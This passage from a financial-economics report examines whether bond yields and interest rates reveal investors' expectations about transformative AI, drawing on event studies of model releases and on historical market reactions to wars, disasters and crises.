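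The economist Philip Trammell has built this into a model of growth. According to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), people in the model quickly tire of more of the same goods but still save a lot because they expect new products to give them better uses for their money. Someone who already has all the food and furniture they want may still save a lot for a medical treatment that doesn't exist yet. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* suggested that a longer lifespan could be such a good.

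Suppose that consumption doubles in ten years and γ is 1. Without new goods, an extra dollar loses half its value, which adds about 6.9 percentage points to the yearly interest rate. If new goods make every dollar 50% more useful, an extra dollar loses only a quarter of its value, and growth adds only about 2.9 points. If they make every dollar twice as useful, an extra dollar keeps its full value, and growth adds nothing to the rate.

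New goods also make measured growth a less reliable guide to prosperity. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by only 1% a year. People soon have plenty of food and spend a growing share of their money on music, so measured growth falls towards 1%. Yet they have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well. Trammell thinks robots able to build more robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in measured output, or the reverse. So even if interest rates correctly implied slow growth in measured output, people's lives could still be transformed.

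How much this weakens the interest-rate argument depends on how much new goods have slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar as people grow richer. Another commenter in the same discussion thought new goods had "significantly mitigated but not overturned" that fall. On that view, investors' beliefs about AI can't be read directly from interest rates, but a low rate is still evidence that most investors don't expect it soon.

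### Would explosive growth drown out the rest?

Defenders of the interest-rate argument can accept most of these objections but reply that they matter only at ordinary growth rates. Ten years of 30% growth would make people nearly 14 times richer. To keep the interest rate from rising, new goods would have to make a dollar 14 times as useful within the decade if γ is 1, or 190 times if γ is 2. Few past inventions suggest an effect close to that size. Uncertainty and fear of disaster would also have to be enormous to offset the 28 percentage points that such growth adds to the interest rate if γ is 1.

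Basil Halperin, who told the Mercatus Center podcast that growth of 10% or more would clearly raise interest rates, takes a similar position. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, he said he looks for "giant changes" in rates rather than small ones because he is sceptical that models of the economy and financial markets predict much in general. He would check any such change against other prices, such as those of the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC, though he saw no definitive way to prove its cause.

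Maresca's second model is a hard test of this reply, because its growth of 11% is above Halperin's threshold. The simple formula predicts that raising growth from 2% to 11% adds 9 percentage points to the rate with γ at 1, and 18 points with γ at 2, but in Maresca's model the rate falls. Even faster growth wouldn't necessarily raise the rate much. If the economy grew by 30% a year but bond buyers' consumption grew by 3% instead of 2%, the formula would add only one point with γ at 1.

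The reply holds if explosive growth reaches the people who buy safe bonds. It could reach them through cheaper goods, government payments or shares in a pension fund. Halperin said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that "skyrocketing inequality" is hard to avoid if AI is truly transformative, but that everyone might still be better off. With γ at 1, if even the poorest bond buyers expected their consumption to grow by 10% a year, the rate would rise by about 8 percentage points, however much the rich gained.

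Maresca's assumption that many savers can't buy shares also describes real workers better than it describes the bond market. Pension funds and insurers own many long-term government bonds and can also buy shares. If they expected shares to return 20 percentage points more than bonds, they would have a strong reason to sell bonds, which would raise the interest rate. They would keep the bonds only if shares looked extraordinarily risky or regulations required it. The fall to near zero is therefore probably not the most likely result of 11% growth, but it is plausible enough that a low rate doesn't rule out such growth.

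The upward push from companies' borrowing for data centres doesn't settle the question either. Andrews and Farboodi point out that good news about future productivity can also lead firms to postpone investments they can't undo. A firm that expects much better chips in two years may put off buying today's, and so borrow less for now.

Low interest rates therefore remain good evidence that investors don't expect a boom that makes nearly everyone much richer within a decade or so. They are much weaker evidence about a boom whose gains go to a few owners. Investors' fear that AI will leave many people poorer, or cause a disaster that most people survive, usually pushes rates down.

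## What bond markets have done as AI advanced

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so it is hard to isolate AI's part. Changes in rates on the days when AI news arrives are easier to interpret. An event study compares how prices move around a certain kind of news with how they move at other times. According to the interest-rate argument, if investors expected powerful AI to bring rapid growth or extinction, long-term yields should rise when AI advances faster than they thought. Yields fell around most of the AI releases that economists have studied.

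### Thirty model releases

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new model. They tracked yields on Treasury bonds and TIPS from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. Average yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release.

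Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, so many of these periods overlap. The study deals with this by splitting each day's change in yield among all the releases nearby:

$$\Delta y_t=\sum_{\tau}\sum_{j=-30}^{30}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{t=\tau+j\}+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in yield on day $t$, each $\tau$ is a release date, and $\alpha_j$ is the typical change $j$ days from a release. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when day $t$ is $j$ days from release $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. A day that comes five days after one release and twelve days before another therefore counts towards both $\alpha_5$ and $\alpha_{-12}$. The sum of the $\alpha_j$ is the total change around a typical release.

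Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders see models early. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public. Early access could explain a fall that starts one week before a release, but it less easily explains one that starts two or three weeks before.

Yields move all the time, so the falls could have been a coincidence. The paper uses two tests to check this. The first draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and counts how often yields moved as much around those dates. The second keeps the real dates but shifts the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This second test allows for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it requires so much later data that it excludes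 releases after early July 2025.

They also divided the releases by whether forecasts of general AI moved earlier or later around the time of each release. The forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where users predict when the first general AI system will appear, meaning a single system that can pass a demanding Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. The table gives the probability of seeing changes in yields at least as large as those observed if the releases had no effect, corrected for the number of different bonds tested. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05.

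| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved the forecast later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell reliably only around the releases that made general AI seem closer. The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and weaker for the longer one, when more unrelated news can affect yields. Over the shorter period, ten-year TIPS yields also tended to fall further the more the forecast date for general AI moved earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.61. The correlation over the longer period was only 0.22, which could easily be chance.

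Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, even though bad news about AI should raise them if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. This is weak support because nearly all of these changes date from 2022 and 2023, before the forecast settled above 95%.

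Other events could have lowered yields. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The falls in long-term yields around the 17 releases remain after adjusting for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. Leaving out any single date barely changes the results, but leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes them statistically insignificant.

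### How much beliefs would have to change

Andrews and Farboodi infer investors' beliefs from the falls by using forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for lending between two future dates. If a ten-year bond yields 2% and a twenty-year bond yields 2.5%, lending from year ten to year twenty earns about 3% a year. They look only at rates more than ten years ahead, to allow time for AI to affect growth.

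Rates for the most distant years fell by about as much as those for nearer years, so the authors think that greater uncertainty about growth had little to do with it. That leaves growth and the extremes, which their model can't separate. In percentage points per release, and relative to other dates,

$$\gamma\,\Delta g+\Delta\delta\approx-0.098$$

where $\Delta g$ is the change in expected yearly growth and $\Delta\delta$ is the change in the yearly chance of either extinction or limitless abundance. If γ is 2 and only growth changed, investors lowered their growth forecast by 0.049 points per release. If only the extremes changed, investors lowered their yearly probability by 0.098 points.

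Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth or 2.93 points in yearly probability. To fall that far, the yearly probability must have started at 2.93% or higher, or about 26% per decade. Investors who believed that would hardly have accepted a 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022. A 1.47-point cut in expected growth is also hard to believe, since growth is normally about 2%. News between releases may have pushed beliefs back the other way. But Andrews and Farboodi find the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible, and they look for other explanations.

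In the first version, from July 2025, they were more willing to accept these interpretations. It covered 17 release dates in 2023 and 2024 from five companies, including China's DeepSeek. Yields fell by about 12 basis points on average. Per release, this implied a fall of either 0.132 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome or, with γ at 2, 0.066 percentage points in expected growth. They concluded that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. The 2026 version has smaller estimates per release, adds the Metaculus comparison and does not choose between explanations.

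The first version also contained a result that should lower confidence in the whole pattern. Yields fell unusually often around releases, but the moves were not unusually large. The authors had expected the opposite, because investors in an efficient market can't know in advance whether the next news will push yields up or down, so important news should cause large moves in both directions. A long series of ordinary-sized falls could mean that AI kept surprising investors in the same way, but it could also occur if the releases happened to coincide with other news.

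### Models that anyone can download

Almost all the models in these studies are closed, meaning the company does not release the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. It covers 24 closed and 23 open models.

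Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield had fallen by 13 to 18 basis points relative to its trend. After an open release, it had risen by 11 to 15 basis points. TIPS yields moved in the same directions but by less. When Björkegren combined the two groups of releases, the average change was close to zero.

This is hard to explain if investors simply react to how fast AI is advancing, since open and closed models use much the same technology. Björkegren checked whether something other than openness could explain the difference, but found no consistent pattern by model quality, how far models lagged behind the best available, or whether open models came from China. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he also found no consistent difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

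Yields may rise after open releases because open models allow many more firms to build their own AI systems, and these firms borrow to do so. Or investors may expect open models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of extinction. Some critics of open release fear that it makes a catastrophe more likely, because users can remove a model's safeguards. But the rise in yields is less certain than the fall after closed releases, and in some of Björkegren's checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought general AI closer, though the result was less statistically significant.

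### Three days instead of twelve weeks

A period of several weeks is bound to include jobs reports, central bank decisions and political news. Christensen and Rudebusch therefore looked at only three days for each release, from the day before to the day after. They argue that investors with money at stake have good reason to work out quickly what any news means. Andrews and Farboodi chose longer periods, partly because information about a model may leak before its release. Christensen and Rudebusch see some merit in the idea that AI's effects take longer to understand, but they think there is a greater risk that other news will distort the results.

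They also tried to separate the two parts of a long-term yield: the short-term rates that investors expect, and the compensation investors demand for the risk of tying up money for years. They used four statistical models to estimate the average short-term real rate that investors expected from five to ten years ahead. This is an estimate of the long-run real rate, once the ups and downs of the economy have passed. They then added up the changes in each estimate, counting only the 75 trading days around AI releases.

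Between November 2022 and September 2025, the estimates of the long-run real rate fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points on those days. Overall, though, the estimates had risen by an average of 116 basis points since their low points in 2020 or 2021. Days around 52 pieces of news about the federal budget accounted for about a fifth of that rise, and the estimates fell around meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Most of the rise therefore came on days with none of these kinds of news.

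The direction of the AI effect is more credible because it appears over three days as well as over several weeks. The study also makes it unlikely that model releases caused the rise in real rates since 2020. It doesn't rule out other AI news as a cause. Christensen and Rudebusch point out that investors may learn about AI gradually from company results, rumours and seeing people use it.

### Why faster AI might lower yields

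Economists have proposed several explanations for the falls, with very different implications for AI harm. The table lists each explanation with a prediction that distinguishes it from the others.

| Why yields might fall when AI advances | What should happen if this is the reason |
|---|---|
| Investors expect slower growth | Forecasts of economic growth fall after releases |
| Investors think extinction or limitless abundance is less likely | Treasuries and TIPS that pay on the same date rise in price by the same proportion |
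| Investors expect growth to improve the government's finances | Insurance against a US default gets cheaper, and Treasury yields fall by more than those of safe companies |
| People who get rich from AI save more | Rates for distant years fall while rates for the next few years rise |
| Workers save more because they fear for their wages, as in Maresca's model | Workers expect lower incomes even as forecasts of total growth rise |
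| Investors fear a disaster that people survive | Insurance against a stock market crash gets more expensive |

Less fear of extinction could be part of the explanation but not all of it, because long-term Treasuries rose in price relative to TIPS.

If yields fell because investors feared a survivable disaster, investors were becoming more worried about AI. Under the previous section's assumptions (γ of 2 and a 40% loss of consumption), the yearly chance of such a disaster would have to rise by only 0.056 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,800, to lower yields by ten basis points. The best available check is the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, calculated from option prices. Björkegren found weak signs that it rises after open releases relative to closed ones. If fear of disaster were lowering yields, the VIX should instead rise after closed releases relative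 to open ones, but his estimates are too noisy to settle the question.

### Are bondholders betting on growth?

The explanation based on public finances comes from Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They argue that a Treasury bond is a claim on the government's future budget surpluses, much as a mortgage bond is a claim on homeowners' payments. Faster growth would make the bonds more valuable by increasing those surpluses.

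Their figures come from Congressional Budget Office projections. If productivity grows by 0.1 percentage points a year less than expected for a decade, the government collects $572 billion less in revenue, but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. Tax revenue follows incomes closely, while spending on programmes such as Medicare depends mostly on how many people are old enough to qualify. The total deficit grows by $388 billion, less than the $529 billion gap between those two amounts, presumably because slower growth also lowers the interest the government pays.

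Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would raise the value of the US government's roughly $32 trillion debt by $1.3 trillion. The gain would be $2.5 trillion if faster growth did not also raise real interest rates. With an extra 0.5 points of growth a year, the debt in 2055 would be about 124% of yearly output instead of 172%.

They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully took it into account, although a note to the article gives 101. For the 17 releases in the original study, they found that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days. If the figure of 70 is right, investors would have to raise their growth forecast by only about a hundredth of a percentage point to cause that fall, which is much easier to believe than the large changes in Andrews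 and Farboodi's model.

But the other evidence doesn't support this explanation well. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if the US government defaults. The yields of financially sound companies fell along with Treasury yields, and the gap between them did not widen significantly around the 17 releases that brought general AI closer. However, good news about AI may make companies safer too, which makes the comparison with company yields weaker evidence.

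TIPS yields also fit Kung and colleagues' breakdown poorly. In that breakdown, about 39 of the 101 basis points should come from lower expected inflation, because a government with sound finances has less need to let inflation erode its debts. TIPS yields should therefore fall noticeably less than ordinary Treasury yields. In Christensen and Rudebusch's data, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by a total of about 99 basis points around AI releases, and the ten-year TIPS yield fell by about 97. These estimates are imprecise, but they imply almost no fall in expected inflation.

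The government might also give away the extra revenue. Kung and colleagues recall that Congress used up the late-1990s surpluses within a few years by cutting taxes in 2001 and 2003.

### Saving by the newly rich

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, has a different explanation for low interest rates. In his model, AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who want to hold wealth for its own sake. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

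$$R=\frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

where ρ is impatience, $W$ is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire to hold wealth. If ρ is 4% and $\theta W$ is one third, the interest rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth then triples, the rate drops to 2%.

Andrews and Farboodi suggest that AI news could lower yields in this way, by leading investors to expect more wealth and more saving. This explanation is compatible with rising consumption, unlike the pessimistic one. In Caballero's model, workers' wages also rise, even though their share of total income falls.

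In the July 2026 revision of Caballero's paper, however, interest rates rise during the boom because companies need money to build data centres. They fall only after the economy has accumulated a great deal of AI capital. If investors believed this, good news about AI should raise rates for the next few years and lower rates for the distant future. Andrews and Farboodi instead found that TIPS yields fell most at short maturities. Christensen and Rudebusch add that neither saving rates nor surveys of expected inflation support any of the explanations they considered, including precautionary saving.

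It is therefore unclear why yields fell. The event studies give some evidence that government bond investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show that these investors think AI is safe.

### Real yields in 2026

Yields fell around many AI releases, but their overall level rose. The yield on 30-year TIPS kept rising after Halperin discussed it in March 2026, from about 2.75% that month to about 3.05% in July. That 0.3-percentage-point rise is about three times the average fall around an AI release, and it has several explanations unrelated to fear of AI.

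Ordinary Treasury yields rose as well. According to NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, the 30-year yield peaked in late May at 5.2%, its highest level since before the financial crisis of 2007–08. It then fell somewhat, but in early September long-term yields again reached their highest levels in years.

Tariffs may have made Treasuries less attractive. Investors normally accept a lower yield on them because they are safe, easy to sell, and tend to gain value when shares fall. NBER describes research by Viral Acharya and Toomas Laarits on how this protection against falling shares broke down in the tariff war. They measure the premium investors pay for Treasuries by comparing them with TIPS combined with inflation contracts, and find that it is usually 10 to 40 basis points. Losing that premium would raise ordinary Treasury yields relative to TIPS yields, so the loss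 can't by itself explain why TIPS yields rose.

Government deficits are a more direct explanation. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors no longer pay as much for the safety of Treasuries and sell them when there is bad news about the budget. If he is right, part of the yield compensates investors for risk in the government's finances, and only the rest could reflect expectations of growth or extinction. Christensen and Rudebusch found that budget news explained only a fifth of the rise in the long-run real rate, but their finding covers the period up to September 2025, so it doesn't settle what happened in 2026.

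War can add to deficits through military spending. It can also raise energy prices, which would affect ordinary Treasury yields more than TIPS yields. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that geopolitical tension may have raised real rates around the world by making it harder for savings to flow between countries.

AI companies are borrowing heavily. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that analysts attributed the rise in May partly to this borrowing, and also to fears of inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve. By August, Goldman Sachs put AI-related debt at $489 billion for the year so far, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025, according to Pound Sterling Live (2026).

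Investors have limited money to lend for long periods, so more corporate bonds can mean higher yields on government bonds. In February, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2026) estimated that about $300 billion of new AI bonds would be equivalent to up to an eighth of what the Treasury was adding to the supply of bonds, after adjusting for the greater sensitivity of longer bonds to interest rates. AI companies have since borrowed more than many people expected. But MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the effect on Treasury yields is strongest when investors treat AI bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries. Since autumn 2025, the extra yield investors demand on many AI bonds over Treasuries has risen, which suggests that they see the two as less alike.

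If AI borrowing is pushing real rates up, the rise shows that companies and their lenders expect AI to make money, but not whether they expect it to harm anyone.

### What AI investment implies about growth

The borrowing also makes it hard to believe that everyone expects AI to slow growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) tries to infer expected growth from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, and the paper estimates $1.09 trillion for 2027. Companies that spent this much without expecting profits to grow accordingly would be risking bankruptcy.

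In the paper's model, a company invests until one more dollar of equipment would only just pay for itself. If its technology becomes twice as productive, it wants twice as much equipment. By this reasoning, AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to justify the planned investment. The paper then assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, and uses share prices to estimate the chance of further jumps after 2030.

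The results range from 5 to 58 percentage points of extra cumulative growth by 2030. Estimated long-run growth averages about 7% a year, with a lot of risk around that figure. These estimates assume that managers are right about what their investments will earn. If managers are overinvesting, as they do during the boom in Caballero's model, their spending reflects only their optimism.

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when growth increases from 2% to 7%. Under their assumptions about how willing people are to put off spending, the faster growth would by itself add about five points, but uncertainty about whether the boom will continue cancels nearly all of this. The extra return that investors demand on shares rises by about three points instead.

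This conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that uncertainty hardly mattered around model releases, although uncertainty could have built up gradually at other times. If Wachter and Wachter are right, expectations of 7% growth could move real rates less than tariffs, deficits and central bank policy might have moved them since 2022.

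## How markets handled earlier dangers

Earlier dangers are a better test of whether investors would foresee an AI disaster than bond yields since 2022. We know how those dangers ended and what investors could have known beforehand, whereas there has been no AI disaster to check the yields against. But the best-known cases are a biased sample, because people retell the ones in which share prices revealed a secret or investors missed a catastrophe, and forget the many dangers that investors ignored and that came to nothing.

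### The bomb, the shuttle and the weather

In the early 1950s the economist Armen Alchian worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US military. He wanted to know which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, but RAND's physicists refused to tell him. So he looked up which companies made the candidates (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) and asked a broker for their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen more than the others. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it.

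The memo no longer exists, but Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructed the study from old newspapers. The share price rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the United States first tested a bomb with solid lithium fuel. It reached $13.125 three weeks after the test and ended the year at $28.75, up 461% for the year. Makers of the other metals gained between 61% and 64%.

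The secret was less well kept than the story suggests. Popular Science had speculated about lithium in hydrogen bombs in 1952, and the Wall Street Journal called lithium the key to a new top-secret bomb a month before the test. Lithium was also selling well for use in grease and ceramics, and in November 1953 the company reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, up from 3 cents a year earlier. In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) retested Alchian's inference with modern statistics. The share's gains in late 1953 look unusual compared with the first seven months of that year, but mostly not when the comparison also includes the months after the tests, when the share price was much more volatile.

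The price probably contained information about the bomb, but Alchian had an easier task than someone trying to work out the danger of AI from prices. He already knew that the bomb needed a fuel and had a short list of candidates, so he only had to compare a few companies.

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 on the morning of 28 January 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, tracked the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors minute by minute. So many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it at 11:52. It ended the day down 11.9%, while the other three lost between 2.1% and 3.3%. Two weeks later the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the rubber seals in the boosters stiffened in the cold. In June the official commission confirmed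 that a failed seal caused the explosion.

Investors may simply have feared a long halt to shuttle flights, which would have hurt Morton Thiokol most. NASA accounted for 18% of its sales, compared with 9% to 12% for the other companies. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this greater dependence on NASA would explain a fall of only about 4.5%. James Surowiecki, who retold the case in a book, accepted in a discussion of *Crowds and market caps* (2005) that it may explain part of the gap. He added that Morton Thiokol also made salt, chemicals and airbags for cars. Shareholders lost about $200 million that day, close to what the accident eventually cost the company in settlements, unprofitable repairs and lost contracts.

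Investors singled out the right company only after the Challenger exploded. Engineers at Morton Thiokol had known about the problem with the seals for at least a year and had advised against launching that morning, but the company's share price had not dropped beforehand. Even if some of them had sold shares, the effect on the price would have been too small to notice. If informed traders had thought the launch had a 5% chance of failing, the expected loss would have been 5% of the 11.9% fall that followed the explosion, or about 0.6% of the share price. The standard deviation of the share's daily return was 1.9%, so a 0.6% fall would have been within its normal daily variation.

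Weather futures give a longer record. These contracts pay according to the temperature at a particular airport over a month. A summer contract counts cooling degree days:

$$\text{CDD}=\sum_{d}\max(T_d-65,\,0)$$

where $T_d$ is the average temperature on day $d$ in degrees Fahrenheit. A day that averages 85°F adds 20 to the count, and a day below 65°F adds nothing. Each degree day is worth $20, so someone who buys a July contract at 300 makes $600 if the month ends at 330.

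*Market Expectations of a Warming Climate* (Schlenker and Taylor, 2019) examined weather futures for eight American cities from 2001 to 2020. It used prices from about four weeks before each month began, too early for forecasts to show whether the month would be unusually hot. Prices for summer months rose by about 2.4 degree days a year, or nearly 50 over the whole period. Temperatures at the airports rose by about 3 degree days a year, a difference small enough to be chance. Across cities and months, prices followed climate models' projections more closely than they followed the local temperature record. In the north-east, however, traders came to expect colder Februaries, which the climate models in the study did not predict but newer research on Arctic air did.

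The traders, mainly insurers and companies exposed to the weather, had clearly learned from climate science. But BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* points out that such prices concern the near future, so they don't show whether investors believe the worst projections for later decades. A trader who ignored warming would also have lost money in many cities and months, while nobody gets that much practice at predicting catastrophes.

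### Two world wars

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austrian throne in Sarajevo. Within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war. Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, gives weekly yields on their government bonds, as quoted in London:

| Government | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
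| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

By 24 July 1914, four days before Austria declared war on Serbia, only Austrian bond yields had risen much. British investors had no doubt that a great war would hurt financial markets. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson 2005) reports that The Economist thought this "obvious", because governments would have to borrow so much. Yet Ferguson found no mention in the English press of financial trouble from the Sarajevo crisis before 22 July.

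By the end of July 1914, it was too late to sell. Vienna's stock exchange closed on 27 July, and London and New York closed on the 31st. London did not reopen until January. People who held British government bonds from before the war had lost 46% of their money by 1920, after inflation. Russia's new Bolshevik government stopped paying its foreign debts in 1918.

Investors may still have judged the odds reasonably. Ferguson doubts that the war seemed likely beforehand, and earlier crises over Morocco and the Balkans had passed without a general war. If investors expected such a war to cut the value of British bonds by 40%, and put its chance at 5%, the danger should have lowered the price by about 2% and raised the yield by about 7 basis points. The British yield had moved by 6 basis points during June alone, so even a fairly worried investor could have accepted the price of 24 July.

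Historians also disagree about why the extra yield on risky foreign bonds shrank in the decades before the war. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that improvements in the borrowing countries explain much of the decline but leave an important part unexplained. It raises the possibility that better protection for lenders, rather than overconfidence, accounts for the rest. This account makes investors look less foolish for accepting low yields in 1913, but it doesn't explain why British yields did not move in the four weeks after Sarajevo.

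Investors anticipated the Second World War much better than the First. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler took office in January 1933. French bonds slid from 1935, and the Bank of England was losing gold and dollars more than a year and a half before the fighting started. Shares in Vickers, Britain's largest arms maker, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936. Germany had given far more open warning this time, and many investors remembered what the last war had done to their savings. Ferguson suggests that such memories affect investors for about 25 years.

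Investors foresaw the Second World War but misjudged how it would affect share prices. American shares had been an excellent refuge in the First World War, so investors moved money into them again. But between September 1939 and May 1945, the main American share index rose by only 6% measured in pounds, while British shares rose by 63%.

### Mortgage securities and the coronavirus

Before 2007, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold the rights to the payments in slices. Whoever owned the riskiest slice took the first losses. The owners of the senior slices lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted at once. Rating agencies thought this so unlikely that they gave the senior slices their top grade. Then house prices fell across the United States, and many borrowers defaulted at once.

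Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) argue in *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* that buyers of such slices considered how likely a loss was but overlooked when it would come. Leaving interest aside, suppose two bonds each promise $1 and have a 1% chance of paying nothing. The first fails at random, while the second fails only in a depression, when an extra dollar is worth five times as much as usual. By the pricing rule from the start of this report, the first is worth about 99 cents and the second about 95 cents, yet both get the same rating if it is based only on the chance of default. An investor who pays 99 cents for the second bond has in effect sold about 5 cents' worth of depression insurance for 1 cent.

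Their test used slices of an index of company debt, which work like slices of mortgages. They compared these slices with put options on the stock market, which pay out in a severe slump, and found that owners of senior slices earned far too little for the risk. If they are right, two groups of investors priced much the same catastrophe very differently at the same time. An observer who looked only at debt would have thought investors were calm and missed the worry reflected in put prices.

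Collin-Dufresne, Goldstein and Yang (2012) disagree. In *On the Relative Pricing of Long-Maturity Index Options and Collateralized Debt Obligations*, they build a model that better accounts for when companies are likely to default, and it fits the prices of both the options and the slices. The economist Ray Ball defends markets more generally in *The Global Financial Crisis and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, where he rejects the claim that an efficient market would have predicted the crash. If investors could foresee a crash next year, they would sell now and the crash would come at once. An efficient price reflects the chance of a crash but not its date. The United States had not seen a nationwide collapse in house prices since the 1930s, so investors may have had good reason to think the chance was small.

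Investors had less excuse in the early weeks of 2020, because the evidence was public and growing. On 20 January China admitted that the new coronavirus passed from person to person, and three days later it sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. The S&P 500 still closed at a record 3,386 on 19 February, about 2% higher than just before China's announcement. The United States had only 15 confirmed cases that day, according to *Black Swans, Dragon Kings and Gray Rhinos* (Ferguson 2020). Shares began to fall sharply the following week, after an outbreak in northern Italy. By 23 March the index had lost 34%.

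A few people made a lot of money when the market fell. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, reported huge profits from put options he bought because he expected other investors to notice the virus soon. Universa, an investment firm, told clients that its crash-protection fund had gained 3,612% in March. Universa buys puts in good times and bad, so its profit doesn't show that it foresaw the pandemic. Wei Dai's profit is better evidence that careful observers could recognize the danger before market prices reflected it, but people who lost money on puts in earlier health scares had less reason to write about it.

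The best defence of the February price is that earlier outbreaks, including SARS in 2003, had ended without a global pandemic. If investors put the chance of a crash like the one that followed at 10%, the index should have been only about 3.4% lower than without the virus, and good news about company profits could have hidden that. By 18 August the index was back at a record, so investors who ignored the virus and never sold lost little. But governments and central banks had spent trillions to bring about that recovery, which few people could have counted on in February. A 30% chance of the crash would have justified a fall of about 10%. It is hard to believe that most investors had carefully considered the spread of the virus and still thought the danger too small to matter.

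### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced this to the public on the evening of 22 October and ordered a naval blockade. The danger did not recede until the 28th. During the crisis, Kennedy spoke of 200 million deaths in a war, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev spoke of 500 million. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The Dow Jones, a US share index, fell about 2% the day after the announcement and recovered the loss by the end of the week.

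Shares had fallen more when the Korean War broke out in June 1950. The Dow dropped from 224 to 214, or about 4.5%, and investors bought shares in copper mines because they expected rearmament to push up prices. The Soviet Union then had at most five usable atomic bombs. Investors thus reacted more strongly to a war they could expect to survive than to one that might have killed most of them.

Ferguson considers several explanations. The public did not know how close the two sides were to war, or that American bombers were on their highest alert of the Cold War. Governments also restricted the movement of money between countries and controlled the price of gold, so people who wanted to move their money had few places to put it. But he thinks the main reason is that nobody could work out how a nuclear war would affect an investment. The Economist wrote that week that investors had "sensibly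 refused" to speculate about it.

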